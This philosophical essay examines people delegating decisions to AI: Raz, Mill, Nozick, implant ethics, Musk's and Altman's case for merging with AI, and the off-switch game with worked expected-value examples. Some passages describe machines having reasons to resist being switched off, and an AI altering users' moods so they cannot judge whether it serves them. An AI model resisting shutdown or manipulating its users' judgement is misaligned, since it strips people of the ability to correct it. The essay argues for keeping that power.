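One way to check a system is to see how often it gives the answer you would have given. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time will agree with a system that is right 90 percent of the time in only 66 cases out of 100. If they trust their own answers, they will conclude that the system is worse than they are. They would agree with a system that is right 60 percent of the time in 54 cases, a gap of only 12. A person who is right 90 percent of the time would see a gap of 24, and could tell the systems apart with perhaps a quarter as many questions. Someone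 who is right only half the time would agree with both systems in 50 cases out of 100, and so could not tell which was better.

People therefore need a check that doesn't depend on their own judgement, and they need it more as that judgement weakens. They can count outcomes, which works well for diagnoses and weather forecasts but badly for choosing a spouse, because nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out. They can also ask people who have kept up their skills, although those people will become rarer if everyone delegates to the same system.

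In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) rejects a version of Raz's argument applied to AI, that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons for a belief. Lange rejects it partly because AI systems give few signs that they are going wrong. A human expert may hesitate, or explain her reasoning badly enough to worry a patient. A system that does neither can seem infallible, and users may assume it has already considered whatever they know.

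Lange would have people add the system's answer to their own evidence and defer to it unless the question falls outside the field in which the system has proved itself, there are signs of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or they know something that the system probably didn't consider. This is sound advice for a doctor reading scans, but someone who has delegated nearly everything would have trouble following it, because noticing most of these warning signs takes some independent knowledge of the subject. Lange argues that weighing the evidence keeps users engaged and so protects their expertise, but nobody can do that for every text message.

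*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and denies that high predictive accuracy makes an AI system an expert that people are obliged to rely on. That may well be right, but someone choosing between 70 and 90 percent accuracy needs the higher figure to be correct and to apply to their question, whether or not the system is an expert. On Raz's view, a system's better judgment isn't a safety concern in itself, but it becomes one when the user can no longer tell whether the system still decides better than they do.

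### Which stages of the scenario Raz's account would permit

Raz's account supports taking advice on some large decisions. If an AI had a well-tested record on heart surgery or mortgages, refusing to listen would be hard to defend. The case for obeying it about a marriage is much weaker, because the record is harder to establish and because many people think they should make that decision themselves.

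The account allows more delegation of small decisions, since few people care about choosing their own lunch. But someone who doesn't mind delegating any particular lunch might mind never deciding anything again. The independence condition can cover this concern if we apply it to the whole arrangement as well as to each choice, so that a perfect record of choosing lunches would not be enough to justify letting the AI make all of the day's decisions.

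Direct control of the body doesn't fit Raz's account well, because he was writing about instructions that a person accepts and tries to follow, and a current that contracts the biceps is not an instruction. A person could accept a general instruction, such as "let the system move your legs when you trip", and tests could show whether people who did so fell less often. If they did, that would justify letting the system move their legs when they trip, but not all day.

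Control of perception and mood is even harder to justify, because it interferes with the user's ability to know whether the system judges better. A user could check the system's record first, as a patient might check an anaesthetist's. But an anaesthetic wears off in a few hours, and other people in the room are watching the patient. Raz's account might allow a temporary change of mood on similar terms. A permanent change would leave the user relying on a check they made years ago, and both they and the system may have changed a lot since then.

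On this account, a person's reasons for obeying the AI become stronger as their own judgment becomes weaker, even if obeying caused the weakness. If years of delegation reduced their accuracy from 70 to 60 percent, going back to deciding alone would mean getting 30 fewer answers right in every 100, instead of 20 fewer. The account gives its strangest result near the point of no return, where a wearer whose neocortex had wasted away would have the best reasons to obey.

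Raz's defenders can reply that people also have a reason to stay capable of managing alone, and that a good authority would take that reason into account before the ability was damaged. The earring may have been doing this when it told each wearer that they would be better off without it, and a wearer who accepted it as the better judge from the start would have taken it off.

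## The view that running one's own life matters even when it goes worse

On Raz's account, the person whose judgement has decayed most has the strongest reasons to obey. Many people find that hard to accept, perhaps because they care about who runs a life as well as how well it goes. Suppose two women become bakers, marry kind men and are equally happy until they die at eighty-five. One chooses her trade and husband herself, after much thought and a few false starts. The other goes along with an AI's choice of both. Anyone who thinks the first woman's life is even slightly better thinks self-direction has some value apart from its results. It is harder to say how much worse her life could go in other ways and still be the better of the two.

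### Mill on choosing a plan of life

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of self-direction in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued against the pressure to follow custom. He thought custom deserved some deference as evidence of what other people had learned. But those people might have had too little experience or misread it, and a custom that was right for most people might be wrong for you. Even a custom that suited you would not improve your judgement if you followed it only because it was the custom. Mill thought that people exercise judgement, perception and even moral preference only when they make choices, and that these abilities, like muscles, improve only with use.

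The AI in the scenario would remove most of these objections. It has a better record than any tradition, and it fits its advice to one person. Mill says that a man can't get a coat that fits unless somebody makes it to measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that a life is no easier to fit. An AI linked to his brain could tailor a life to him. Mill's case against the AI would then depend almost entirely on the fact that the man no longer uses some of his abilities.

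Part of Mill's case is that people who never choose will choose badly when they have to. This matters less if the AI never fails. But Mill also values these abilities for themselves. He grants that someone could stay on a good path without them, but asks what such a person would be worth in comparison. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers, and he thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace even the imperfect people of his day with these machines.

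The example is less relevant than it looks, because replacing people with machines would also remove everyone's happiness. The second baker still enjoys her bread and her husband, so it is much less obvious that she has lost something important. Mill does say that a man's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", but only if the man has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience.

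Mill's description of conformity is more relevant to withdrawal. He thought that most people in his day never asked what they would prefer. In his view, it didn't occur to them to want anything except what was customary, and eventually they had no nature of their own left to follow. If this happened to someone who had taken four hundred recommendations a day for years, they could be able to turn the AI off but have no wish to. However, Mill was giving his impression of Victorian England, and copying the neighbours is different from taking advice designed for one person.

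### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

Mill wants people to be free to manage their own affairs badly, but he agrees with the law that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void. He says we leave people's choices alone out of regard for their liberty, and because a man's choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least endurable. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act. If he is still a slave ten years later, that doesn't show he finds slavery endurable, because he can't leave. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom can't require that people be free to give up their freedom.

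Mill's argument doesn't depend on the slaveholder being cruel, so it still applies if the AI aims only to make the person happy. If a slave stays with a kind master, that is no evidence that the arrangement is good for him, because he would have had to stay with a cruel one too. The earring's wearers kept it on, which was evidence in its favour while they could still have managed without it, but that evidence weakened as their brains wasted away.

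Mill's argument allows some irreversible choices. Someone who has a child, or lets a surgeon amputate a leg, loses some options but goes on choosing among the rest, whereas a person who permanently delegates every decision gives up choosing altogether. Permanently delegating only one's investments lies somewhere in between. Mill accepted that people constantly have to agree to particular limits on their freedom, but he doubted that any agreement, except one about money, should leave people no liberty to withdraw.

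Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian writer whom Mill admired, thought that agreements involving personal services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time. An arrangement with an AI that ended each year unless the person renewed it would meet this condition. Mill thought this view too simple, because other people may have built their lives around a promise. If a wearer took the earring off after twenty years, her husband and children might have such a complaint, because they had lived all that time with the patient and organised woman it helped her to be. Mill thought such claims mattered a great deal morally but should have little effect on the legal freedom to leave.

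These arguments are about contracts, but a person could pass the scenario's point of no return without signing one. A court could declare them free to leave, but that wouldn't help if they could no longer manage alone. To protect what Mill cared about, a person would need to keep the ability to leave as well as the right, and Mill doesn't discuss how to guarantee that.

### The experience machine

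The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of whether anything matters besides how life feels. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) asks readers to imagine that scientists could stimulate their brains so that they seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while they were really floating in a tank. Most people say they would not plug in for life. Nozick thought this was because we want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with reality. He calls someone who has been in the tank for a long time an "indeterminate blob", about whom there is no answer to whether they are brave or kind (quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine*).

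An earring wearer has real children and real money, so they don't lose contact with reality unless a device also controls what they perceive. Nozick's other reasons apply even without that control. If the AI chose the plot, the sentences and the movements of the fingers on the keys, the novel would be real, but it would be odd to congratulate the person on writing it. The person in Nozick's tank is better off than the wearer in one respect, because they come out every two years to choose their experiences for the next two. The earring makes every choice, and the wearer never has to take it off.

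The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the machine because they like the life they have. He reversed the story, telling people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported how many chose to:

| What people learned about their real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum security prison | 13% |
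| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared greatly about living in reality, far more than half should have chosen to leave for Monaco. De Brigard argues that people value their present life whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds that people's dislike of risk may also affect their answers. But the results have other explanations. Leaving the machine might mean losing everyone you know, and a woman who stays for her husband's sake has a better reason than a dislike of change. The participants were also all students.

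Dan Weijers went further in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, arguing that a bias towards the present state best explained the usual answer to Nozick. He later tested several versions of the story in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014). Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's version changed the answers by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger changed them by another 12, and removing the advantage of the present state by 12 more. Attachment to the present state therefore accounts for less than a third of the total change, although choosing for a stranger may already have removed some of that attachment.

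These experiments weaken the claim that people care deeply about reality. We can learn much less from them about self-direction, because nobody in them had to choose between running their own life and letting a better judge run it. But they do suggest a problem for withdrawal. If people tend to prefer whatever life they already have, they will be biased against linking themselves to an AI at first, but biased towards staying linked after twenty years. Their wish to continue would then be weak evidence that the arrangement was good for them, even if the AI had never altered their mood.

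### Approving of what moves you

Nobody chooses their genes or their first language, so running your own life can't mean creating yourself from nothing. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gave an influential account of what makes an action your own. He pointed out that people have desires about their desires, and compared two addicts who crave the same drug. One hates his craving and wishes it didn't move him to act, while the other is glad of it and would try to renew it if it faded. The second addict's will isn't free, because the craving would move him to act whether he liked it or not, but Frankfurt thought he still takes the drug of his own free will.

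A contented person who can't stop using the AI is in much the same position. They do what they want and are glad to want it, so Frankfurt would have little objection to any particular action. But they would carry on even if they came to hate the arrangement, so their will isn't free. An old earring wearer may be worse off, because someone with hardly any neocortex might have become what Frankfurt called a "wanton", a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it. ussri could reply that the caring now happens in the earring.

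Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), treated autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in the light of one's deeper values. People can use this capacity to give up control, as Odysseus did in Dworkin's example. He had his sailors tie him to the mast so that the Sirens couldn't lure him onto the rocks, and told them to ignore any later order to release him. He gave up control of the ship for a while to get what he wanted, and the sailors untied him once the danger had passed. By Dworkin's standard, someone could let an AI choose their meals and their job and remain autonomous, provided they could still step back and change the arrangement. They would lose that autonomy past the point of no return, even if they were pleased with the arrangement.

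### Approval that the device produces

Both accounts depend on what people think of their own desires, which a device that affects mood might also change. In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas imagine Victor, a pianist with bipolar disorder who agrees to an implant that steadies his emotions. It works, but he loses his passion for music. Later the implant begins to damage his dexterity. Other treatments could save his playing, but he no longer cares about it, so he consents to keeping the implant. He understands the facts, passes the usual tests of mental capacity and is under no pressure from anyone.

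Kiener and Douglas think it would be reckless for Victor's doctors simply to accept his consent to keeping the implant, because the implant may be producing that consent. Asking him whether he approves of his new indifference wouldn't help, since the implant could have produced that approval too. Kiener and Douglas suggest weakening or pausing the implant while he decides, or asking him before treatment how doctors should handle his later consent. Victor is a hypothetical patient, but some real patients' wishes have changed under brain stimulation.

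Some philosophers therefore look at where a desire came from. John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), proposed roughly that a desire is your own if you didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if you had paid attention to it. He also required that you were thinking clearly and that the process hadn't damaged your ability to reflect. Victor would probably have resisted if he had seen the implant wearing away his love of music. The answer is less clear for someone who delegates gradually. Hardly anyone would resist letting an AI choose one breakfast, but a woman of twenty-five might well resist if she could see the next forty years of delegation at once.

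She might also be horrified to learn that she would become a landlord. Christman's test helps to separate the cases because it applies to the process as well as the result. If she became a landlord because she met different people and changed her mind, she might dislike the result without objecting to how it came about.

Alfred Mele makes a similar point in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard at philosophy because of values she developed over many years. Beth works less and has other interests, until their dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. When Beth reflects on her new devotion to philosophy, she approves of it as fully as Ann approves of hers. Mele thinks only Ann's values are autonomous, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to examine and control what she values, and she can't get rid of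 the values they gave her.

On Mele's view, it matters greatly whether the AI persuades people or adjusts their mood directly. A person can examine an argument and reject it, at least if they have time, while a current that makes them content bypasses their judgement. However, Mele makes an exception for people who arrange such a change in themselves. If Beth had hired the brainwashers, her new values might have been her own, and the person in the scenario did ask for the link.

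How much the original request can cover depends partly on whether the person could understand what they were agreeing to. Kiener and Douglas describe a student called Alex with a hypothetical implant that gives him a strong urge to rest when a seizure is likely. He finds the urge hard to resist, but they think the implant can still increase his autonomy, because it serves his own aim of avoiding seizures and lets him do more. Alex could understand what he was agreeing to, but someone who agreed to have whatever feelings an AI thought best for the next forty years could not. If they also gave up the power to change their mind, they would be close to signing Mill's slave contract.

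### Habits and machines

Most of what people do is already automatic, and in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher uses this against critics who say AI assistants undermine autonomy. People concentrate intensely when learning to drive, but later they do it while thinking about dinner. If a man says "I love you" back to his partner without thinking, is that any better than having an app send the message? Danaher calls this the paradox of internal automaticity. People who object to automation by machines but not by habit need to explain the difference.

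Danaher considers three answers. First, critics could accept that thoughtlessness is equally bad in both cases, at least where an act's value depends on conscious attention. Second, they could say that people control their habits, while a company may control the app. Danaher replies that cultures also instil habits that serve other people, such as automatic deference to social superiors. Third, critics could say that habits have deeper biological and cultural roots, but this doesn't explain why deeper roots matter. He concludes that the paradox weakens the objections to AI assistants but doesn't defeat them.

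Bauer and Dubljević (2020), in *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity*, reply that the two kinds of automation aren't equivalent, because a large amount of internal automaticity is essential to our sense of autonomy and the same isn't true of the external kind. Habits can help by freeing attention. A pianist who plays the notes without thinking about them can think about how the piece should sound. But a good machine can free someone's attention too, and some habits, such as nail-biting, do nothing for autonomy.

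A better test is whether the person can interrupt the process and take over. Drivers can usually override their habits, and they can override cruise control by pressing the brake. The test also works for implants, which are inside the skull but may follow instructions from elsewhere. *Human autonomy with AI in the loop* draws a related distinction, based on Dennett's work, between self-control and remote control. In *Before You Think*, Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) discuss a theory in which AI supplements or supplants people's own intuition and deliberation, leading to "cognitive surrender". They think the theory faces significant challenges, but an AI that supplements someone's thinking leaves them better able to take over than one that supplants it.

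Someone who follows advice they don't understand can still have their own reason for trusting the adviser. Danaher accepts that such deference can become a serious problem, but he thinks this happens only if it becomes completely automatic in the person's mind. The earring's wearers reach that stage once they respond to its clicks by reflex. Their obedience is then a habit in their own nervous system, but they may be no more able to interrupt it than if the earring had moved their limbs by wire.

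### Whether the view values effort for its own sake

Another objection is that people who praise self-direction are really praising hard work. Danaher quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who compared thinking to cavalry charges, which an army should save for decisive moments. Danaher hated tracking his spending and did it badly until his bank's software took over. He now saves more money and is presumably worse at budgeting, which doesn't bother him. He adds that AI could help people who are so short of money or time that worrying about the shortage uses up their attention. They might have more say over their lives if they delegated some decisions.

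Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, agree that a man called Theodore may reasonably let an adviser invest his retirement savings, even if he never learns to invest. They worry more about moral choices. If Theodore always followed a machine on serious moral questions and could justify his actions only by repeating its reasons, they think he would have failed to develop an important part of himself. They object less to a machine that questions him until he reaches a better view of his own.

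Effort and self-direction often occur separately. A conscript who digs trenches all day works very hard but decides almost nothing. A woman who has known for years what she wants can turn down a job in a second. An AI could make its user train for a marathon, which would take enormous effort without giving them any more say over their life. Someone can therefore value self-direction and still welcome a machine that saves effort, such as a dishwasher. The objection is stronger against Mill, who thought abilities valuable partly because people develop them by using them.

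Danaher suggests avoiding AI assistance when the task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to be widespread and the practical benefits are small. This is sensible advice about any one task. But a person could apply it to cooking, then to taxes, then to choosing friends if they didn't enjoy doing so, and end up with nothing left to decide. To avoid this, they would have to keep some decisions about the whole arrangement, such as what to delegate and whether to continue delegating it. That might take a few days a year, provided they remained able to act on what they decided.

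Keeping these decisions would still mean making more mistakes. Few people would accept 20 extra mistakes in every 100, as in the earlier example, when choosing the dose of a heart drug, and they wouldn't have to under Raz's independence condition. Many might accept them when choosing a career. Someone who holds this view can consistently let the AI prevent fatal mistakes, because a person who dies can no longer run their own life.

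## The view that merging with AI would protect people from it

Someone who never delegated a decision to an AI could still lose control of their life if machines far more capable than people came to run the world. Some technology entrepreneurs therefore want to join people to AI. They hope a person with a fast link to an AI could keep pace with it, and that the two would share aims because they would be parts of one system. On this view, the close link that alarms readers of the earring story would make people safer.

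### The case for merging

Elon Musk has long said that one purpose of Neuralink is to protect people from AI by merging them with it. In *Elon Musk*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that people won't be able to outthink a digital superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, and so should join it. He wanted Neuralink's brain-computer link to exist before such an AI did, or soon afterwards.

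Musk's argument is mainly about speed. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024, he estimated that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. He said an AI might communicate at a trillion bits per second, and that talking to a person would be like talking to a tree for such an AI. He also worries about who will have the AI. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes his hope that the link will stop governments and large corporations from monopolising intelligence. A great many people would need a link for that to happen, which is partly why he wants to automate the surgery.

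Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In *The Merge* (2017), he argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can. He thought it would be better to have one team whose members all cared about each other, and called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He expected superhuman AI to arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first, so he didn't think people could avoid the problem by not building it. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* (2026) adds that the limits needed to prevent this would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion.

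But two people can be on the same team without being physically joined, and joining things doesn't make their aims agree. Aims can conflict even within one person, as they do in Frankfurt's addict who hates his craving. As evidence that the merge has already begun, Altman says that phones tell us what to do and social media feeds determine how we feel. He admits he finds the algorithms very hard to resist, and says they optimise for whatever their creators tell them to. If this is a merge, it has made people easier to influence without giving the machines people's aims.

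### Warwick's experiments on himself

The engineer Kevin Warwick tried linking himself to machines long before Neuralink existed. In 1998 a doctor put a radio tag 22 millimetres long into his upper left arm. It let him open doors and control lights, and a voice said "Hello" when he came in the front door. In a later experiment, surgeons put an array of 100 electrodes into a nerve in his arm. Signals from the nerve controlled a robot hand over the internet, between New York and Reading in England, and signals from the hand's fingertips gave him a sense of force. He also received information from an ultrasonic sensor and exchanged simple signals with his wife's nervous system.

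Warwick (2016), in *Transhumanism*, describes speech as slow and imprecise, and thinks that connecting a brain to a computer network could give a person some of the machines' intelligence and senses. He accepts that someone who connects their nervous system to a networked computer lets their autonomy be compromised, while someone wearing glasses remains autonomous even if the glasses contain a computer. He asks whether it is morally acceptable for connected people to become "mere nodes" on an intelligent machine network, but doesn't answer. His experiments do little to answer it, because the robot hand in them gave him a sensation but made no decisions for him.

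Warwick also wonders whether enhanced people would regard everyone else as we now regard cows or chimpanzees. He says he would be happy with this as long as he was enhanced himself, but that people who wanted to remain human might not be. This is a problem for Altman's argument, because the conflict between two species could reappear as one between people who had merged and people who hadn't. Musk's plan to make the link widely available would reduce the problem, but not for anyone who refused it.

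### Whether AI would serve people as the cortex serves emotion

Musk hopes that a superior AI would serve people, and he bases this hope on a comparison with the brain. The limbic system, a group of older structures involved in emotion, produces hunger, anger and sexual desire. The cortex does the thinking and planning. Musk says the cortex is vastly more intelligent but spends much of its effort satisfying the limbic system's urges, so that "the dumb thing controls the smart thing". His favourite example is how much thought people put into having sex without wanting children. He says that phones and computers already form a third layer, and that a superintelligent AI could be a much better one. In 2024 he suggested that people might still be useful to it as a "source of will".

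The more intelligent party doesn't always set the goals, since a brilliant accountant can work for a foolish millionaire. But the cortex and the limbic system cooperate because they evolved together in one body, and both die if it starves. A company trains an AI separately, and the AI could go on running after its user died. A fast connection between the brain and the AI wouldn't reproduce that shared history. Developers would have to give the AI suitable goals first, and if they knew how to do that, an AI outside the skull could be safe too.

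Musk also assumes that the limbic system sets the goals. When his interviewer, Lex Fridman, objected that people also want to relieve suffering, Musk agreed that some do and said that he wanted to understand the universe, which he called a fairly cerebral goal. But if the cortex can have its own goals, it doesn't only serve the limbic system. It sometimes overrules it, as when a hunger striker ignores her appetite for weeks. A third layer with its own goals might likewise overrule the other two. Neuroscientists generally regard this division of the brain as too simple, although Musk could restate his argument with better anatomy.

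Even if the AI did serve the limbic system, people might not like the result. The man who would choose to care for his difficult father wants more than comfort and pleasure. A dog is also a source of will, in that its owner feeds it when it is hungry and walks it when it is restless, but the owner is in charge. The earring's wearers are an even closer match to people with such an AI, because the earring kept them happy while their neocortices wasted away. Musk says he has never met anyone who wants to lose either their cortex or their limbic system, but people who want to keep their cortex might still stop using it.

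Musk's recent remarks fit the comparison badly. In Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el avance de la IA* (2026), he says it is hard to imagine the monkeys staying in charge if AI exceeds human intelligence by more than humans exceed chimpanzees. According to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial por una razón*, he said in October 2026 that he hoped AI would be nice to us. He could reply that the limbic system is connected to the cortex, whereas chimpanzees are not connected to human brains. But in 2019 he said only that the chance of Neuralink letting people merge with AI was "above zero percent". He may think merging is unlikely to work but worth trying because the alternatives look worse, which is easier to defend than the claim that it would work.

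### What a faster link would change

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave several reasons in *Superintelligence* (2014) for doubting that implants would make people much more intelligent. Brain surgery can cause bleeding and infection. A paralysed patient might accept those risks, but a healthy person has little reason to, because a computer outside the body offers most of the same benefits. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the brain is very good at interpreting them. More data would do little good unless the rest of the brain could process it faster. To achieve that, engineers would have to replace most of the brain with what amounted to a human-level AI, which they could build without implanting it in anyone.

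Engineers may be able to avoid the surgery. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) describes Bridge Neurotech, a company that plans to read the brain with a wearable ultrasound device. Musk can also answer the point about the retina, because he mainly complains that people are slow to get information out.

Bostrom's point about processing is harder to answer. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, mdserruya argues that the brain's timing limits how fast it can work, and that "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo". Musk hoped in 2024 that implants might reach a million bits per second in about five years. At that rate, a person would need almost twelve days to send a message that his imagined AI could send in one second. Musk also conceded that faster communication would probably become wordier, and that compressing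 an idea into a few words can help people work out what matters.

The person would therefore be a very slow partner. Suppose a merged pair makes 10,000 decisions a day, and the person can consider one a minute for sixteen hours. The person would consider 960, and the AI would make the rest, more than 90 percent, alone. The person might not improve those 960 much either. As in the earlier example, someone who is right less often than the system improves the results only if they can tell which of its answers to overrule.

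Musk could reply that the person only needs to tell the AI what to aim for, not check its work. In that case they hardly need a faster link, since saying "I want to live near my sister" takes about two seconds. If they also have to check how the AI pursues those aims, a faster link isn't enough, because they still think at the speed of a brain.

A better argument for speed is that people often can't put their aims into words. A woman planning a house might not be able to describe what she wants but might recognise it at once among a hundred sketches. A device that read her reactions could learn her taste faster than one that asked questions. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says fast interfaces will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals.

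However, first reactions can be misleading. In *Nita Farahany on the neurotechnology already being used to convict criminals*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, law professor Nita Farahany points out that a person's brain might reveal a prejudice they are trying to overcome. A device that acted on that prejudice would serve a desire the person rejects. Noisy signals also force the AI to fill gaps with guesses, so the person might not know how much of the resulting "intent" was theirs.

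### Influence in both directions

Fortune (2022) objected that because Musk wants signals to travel both ways, superintelligent machines could use the implants to control people just as easily as people could use them to stay dominant. Musk's plans do include sending signals into the brain. In 2019 he talked about triggering individual neurons and asking people how their perception or mood changed.

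Doctors already have good reasons to use devices that change a patient's emotions. Farahany describes a woman with severe depression whose implant detected the brain activity that accompanied her worst symptoms and interrupted it, restoring a normal range of emotions. Farahany also worries that someone could hack a headset that stimulates the brain and disable its wearer with vertigo. An AI with such access could alter the feelings a person relies on to judge whether the AI is serving them well.

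Engineers could respond by building a link that reads the brain without stimulating it. This would deal with Musk's complaint about slow speech, and the AI could answer on a screen. Such a link would be much safer, but it could still give whoever receives the data power over the person. Farahany imagines an employee whose earbuds record her brain activity. Her boss offers her a 2 percent raise, and she asks for 10. The company can afford 10, but her boss sees from the recording that she was delighted by the first offer and frightened when she asked for more, so he refuses. An AI that read a person's reactions all day could learn in far more detail what persuades them, and whether it spread power more widely, as Musk hopes, would depend on who ran it.

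### What the devices do now

No existing device tests the claim that merging would protect people. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says*. It reads signals from the motor cortex, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that people with paralysis use it to control computers, phones and robotic limbs. In *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, Vance writes of the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, having AI "fused right into his brain", but the abilities Vance describes are moving a cursor, sending texts and playing chess on a laptop. These matter a great deal to a man paralysed from the neck down, but they don't help him keep pace with a superintelligence.

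The founders' predictions go much further. Teslarati reported in 2024 that Musk thought Neuralink could have more than 1,000 implants in patients in 2026. Tesla North counted 21 people in its trials in January 2026, and Infobae still reported at least 21 that October. Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, is working towards putting a chip in an otherwise healthy person by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. Musk expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of humanity in about five years. If both timelines are right, hardly any healthy people will have an implant by then.

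Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is further from a product. Its founders told Core Memory in January 2026 that they would start with ultrasound, combined with proteins that make brain cell activity easier to detect (*OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*). They haven't said how they would get the proteins into the brain, and Core Memory notes that most of the technology doesn't yet exist in a form usable in a medical device. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, citing Nature, says the technology will take decades to develop.

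Alex Blania, one of the company's founders, gave Core Memory a different reason for building the device. He said such a device was as important as artificial general intelligence because it would make AI meaningful to people and widen their experience of the world. That might be a good reason to want one, but it doesn't support Altman's earlier claim that merging would prevent a conflict.

### Leaving when others stay linked

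If merging did let people keep pace with AI, withdrawal could become difficult even for someone whose own abilities were intact. Suppose most lawyers in a city had links that let them prepare a case in an hour. One of them would be free to disconnect and would still remember the law, but she would struggle to find clients. Research & Development World quotes Musk's promise that people would "have the option of merging with AI". The more people took that option, the harder it would be for others to refuse it or to withdraw later.

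## The view that the danger is losing the power to correct the system

A lawyer who can't afford to disconnect has a serious problem only if her link is harming her, or starts to. Many people who work on AI safety think users should plan for that case. They can accept that an AI makes better decisions than its user, and even that the user should usually follow it, but still think it reckless to give up the means of stopping it.

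An AI could be better than a person at nearly everything and still be wrong about what that person wants. Suppose a device that aims only at happiness books a flight abroad for a man who would rather stay and care for his difficult father. Being able to overrule the device would limit his loss to the price of the ticket, instead of the ten years he would have spent with his father.

Suppose an AI that nobody can stop has a 5 percent chance of misunderstanding what its user wants from life, and a misunderstanding would spoil all forty of the user's remaining years. The user loses two years on average. If the AI instead has a 30 percent chance of misunderstanding, but the user notices after a year and corrects it, the average loss is only 0.3 years. The AI that nobody can stop would be the better choice only if it misunderstood fewer than 0.75 percent of its users. That may be possible, but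 it would be hard to establish, because an AI with exactly that failure rate would still have about a one in eight chance of satisfying 274 users in a row, as the earring did.

These figures are for a user who corrects only real mistakes. People also stop things that are going well, so the value of an off switch depends on the user's judgment.

### The off-switch game

Almost any goal gives a machine some reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no fear of death, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and three co-authors looked for a design that would remove this reason. Their paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), proposes that a robot should aim at what a person wants while being unsure what that is. The robot should then treat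 her attempt to switch it off as evidence that its plan was bad for her.

In their model, the robot has one plan, which is worth U to the person. U is positive if the plan would be good for her and negative if it would be bad. Only she knows U. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or tell her about the plan and wait. If it waits, she either allows the plan or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0, whoever does it.

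If the robot acts at once, the result is worth E[U], the average of the possible values of U weighted by their probabilities. Without asking, then, the best it can do is max(E[U], 0), the larger of E[U] and 0. If it asks a perfectly rational person, she allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is U or 0, whichever is larger, so asking is worth E[max(U, 0)]. In every possible case, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average therefore can't be smaller than E[U] or 0:

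E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The two sides are equal only if the robot is already sure that the plan would do no harm, or sure that it would do no good.

Suppose the robot plans to sell a woman's house and move her to the seaside. It estimates a 0.6 chance that she would love this (U = +10) and a 0.4 chance that she would hate it (U = −10). Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking her first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she can refuse a move she would hate. If the robot disabled its switch and went ahead, it would give up 4 by its own calculation.

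A more confident robot still gains by asking, but it gains less. If it is 90 percent sure that she would love the seaside, acting is worth 8 and asking is worth 9. If it is 99 percent sure, the figures are 9.8 and 9.9. Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve this, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies does less good for its user, and that the loss grows when it has more plans to choose from.

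### People who give the wrong answer

Real people don't always know what is good for them. Suppose the woman gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Asking her is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, or 6 − 10e. This is more than 2, the value of acting without asking, only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 90 percent sure, asking is worth 9 − 10e and acting is worth 8, so e must be below 0.1. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot should ask only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

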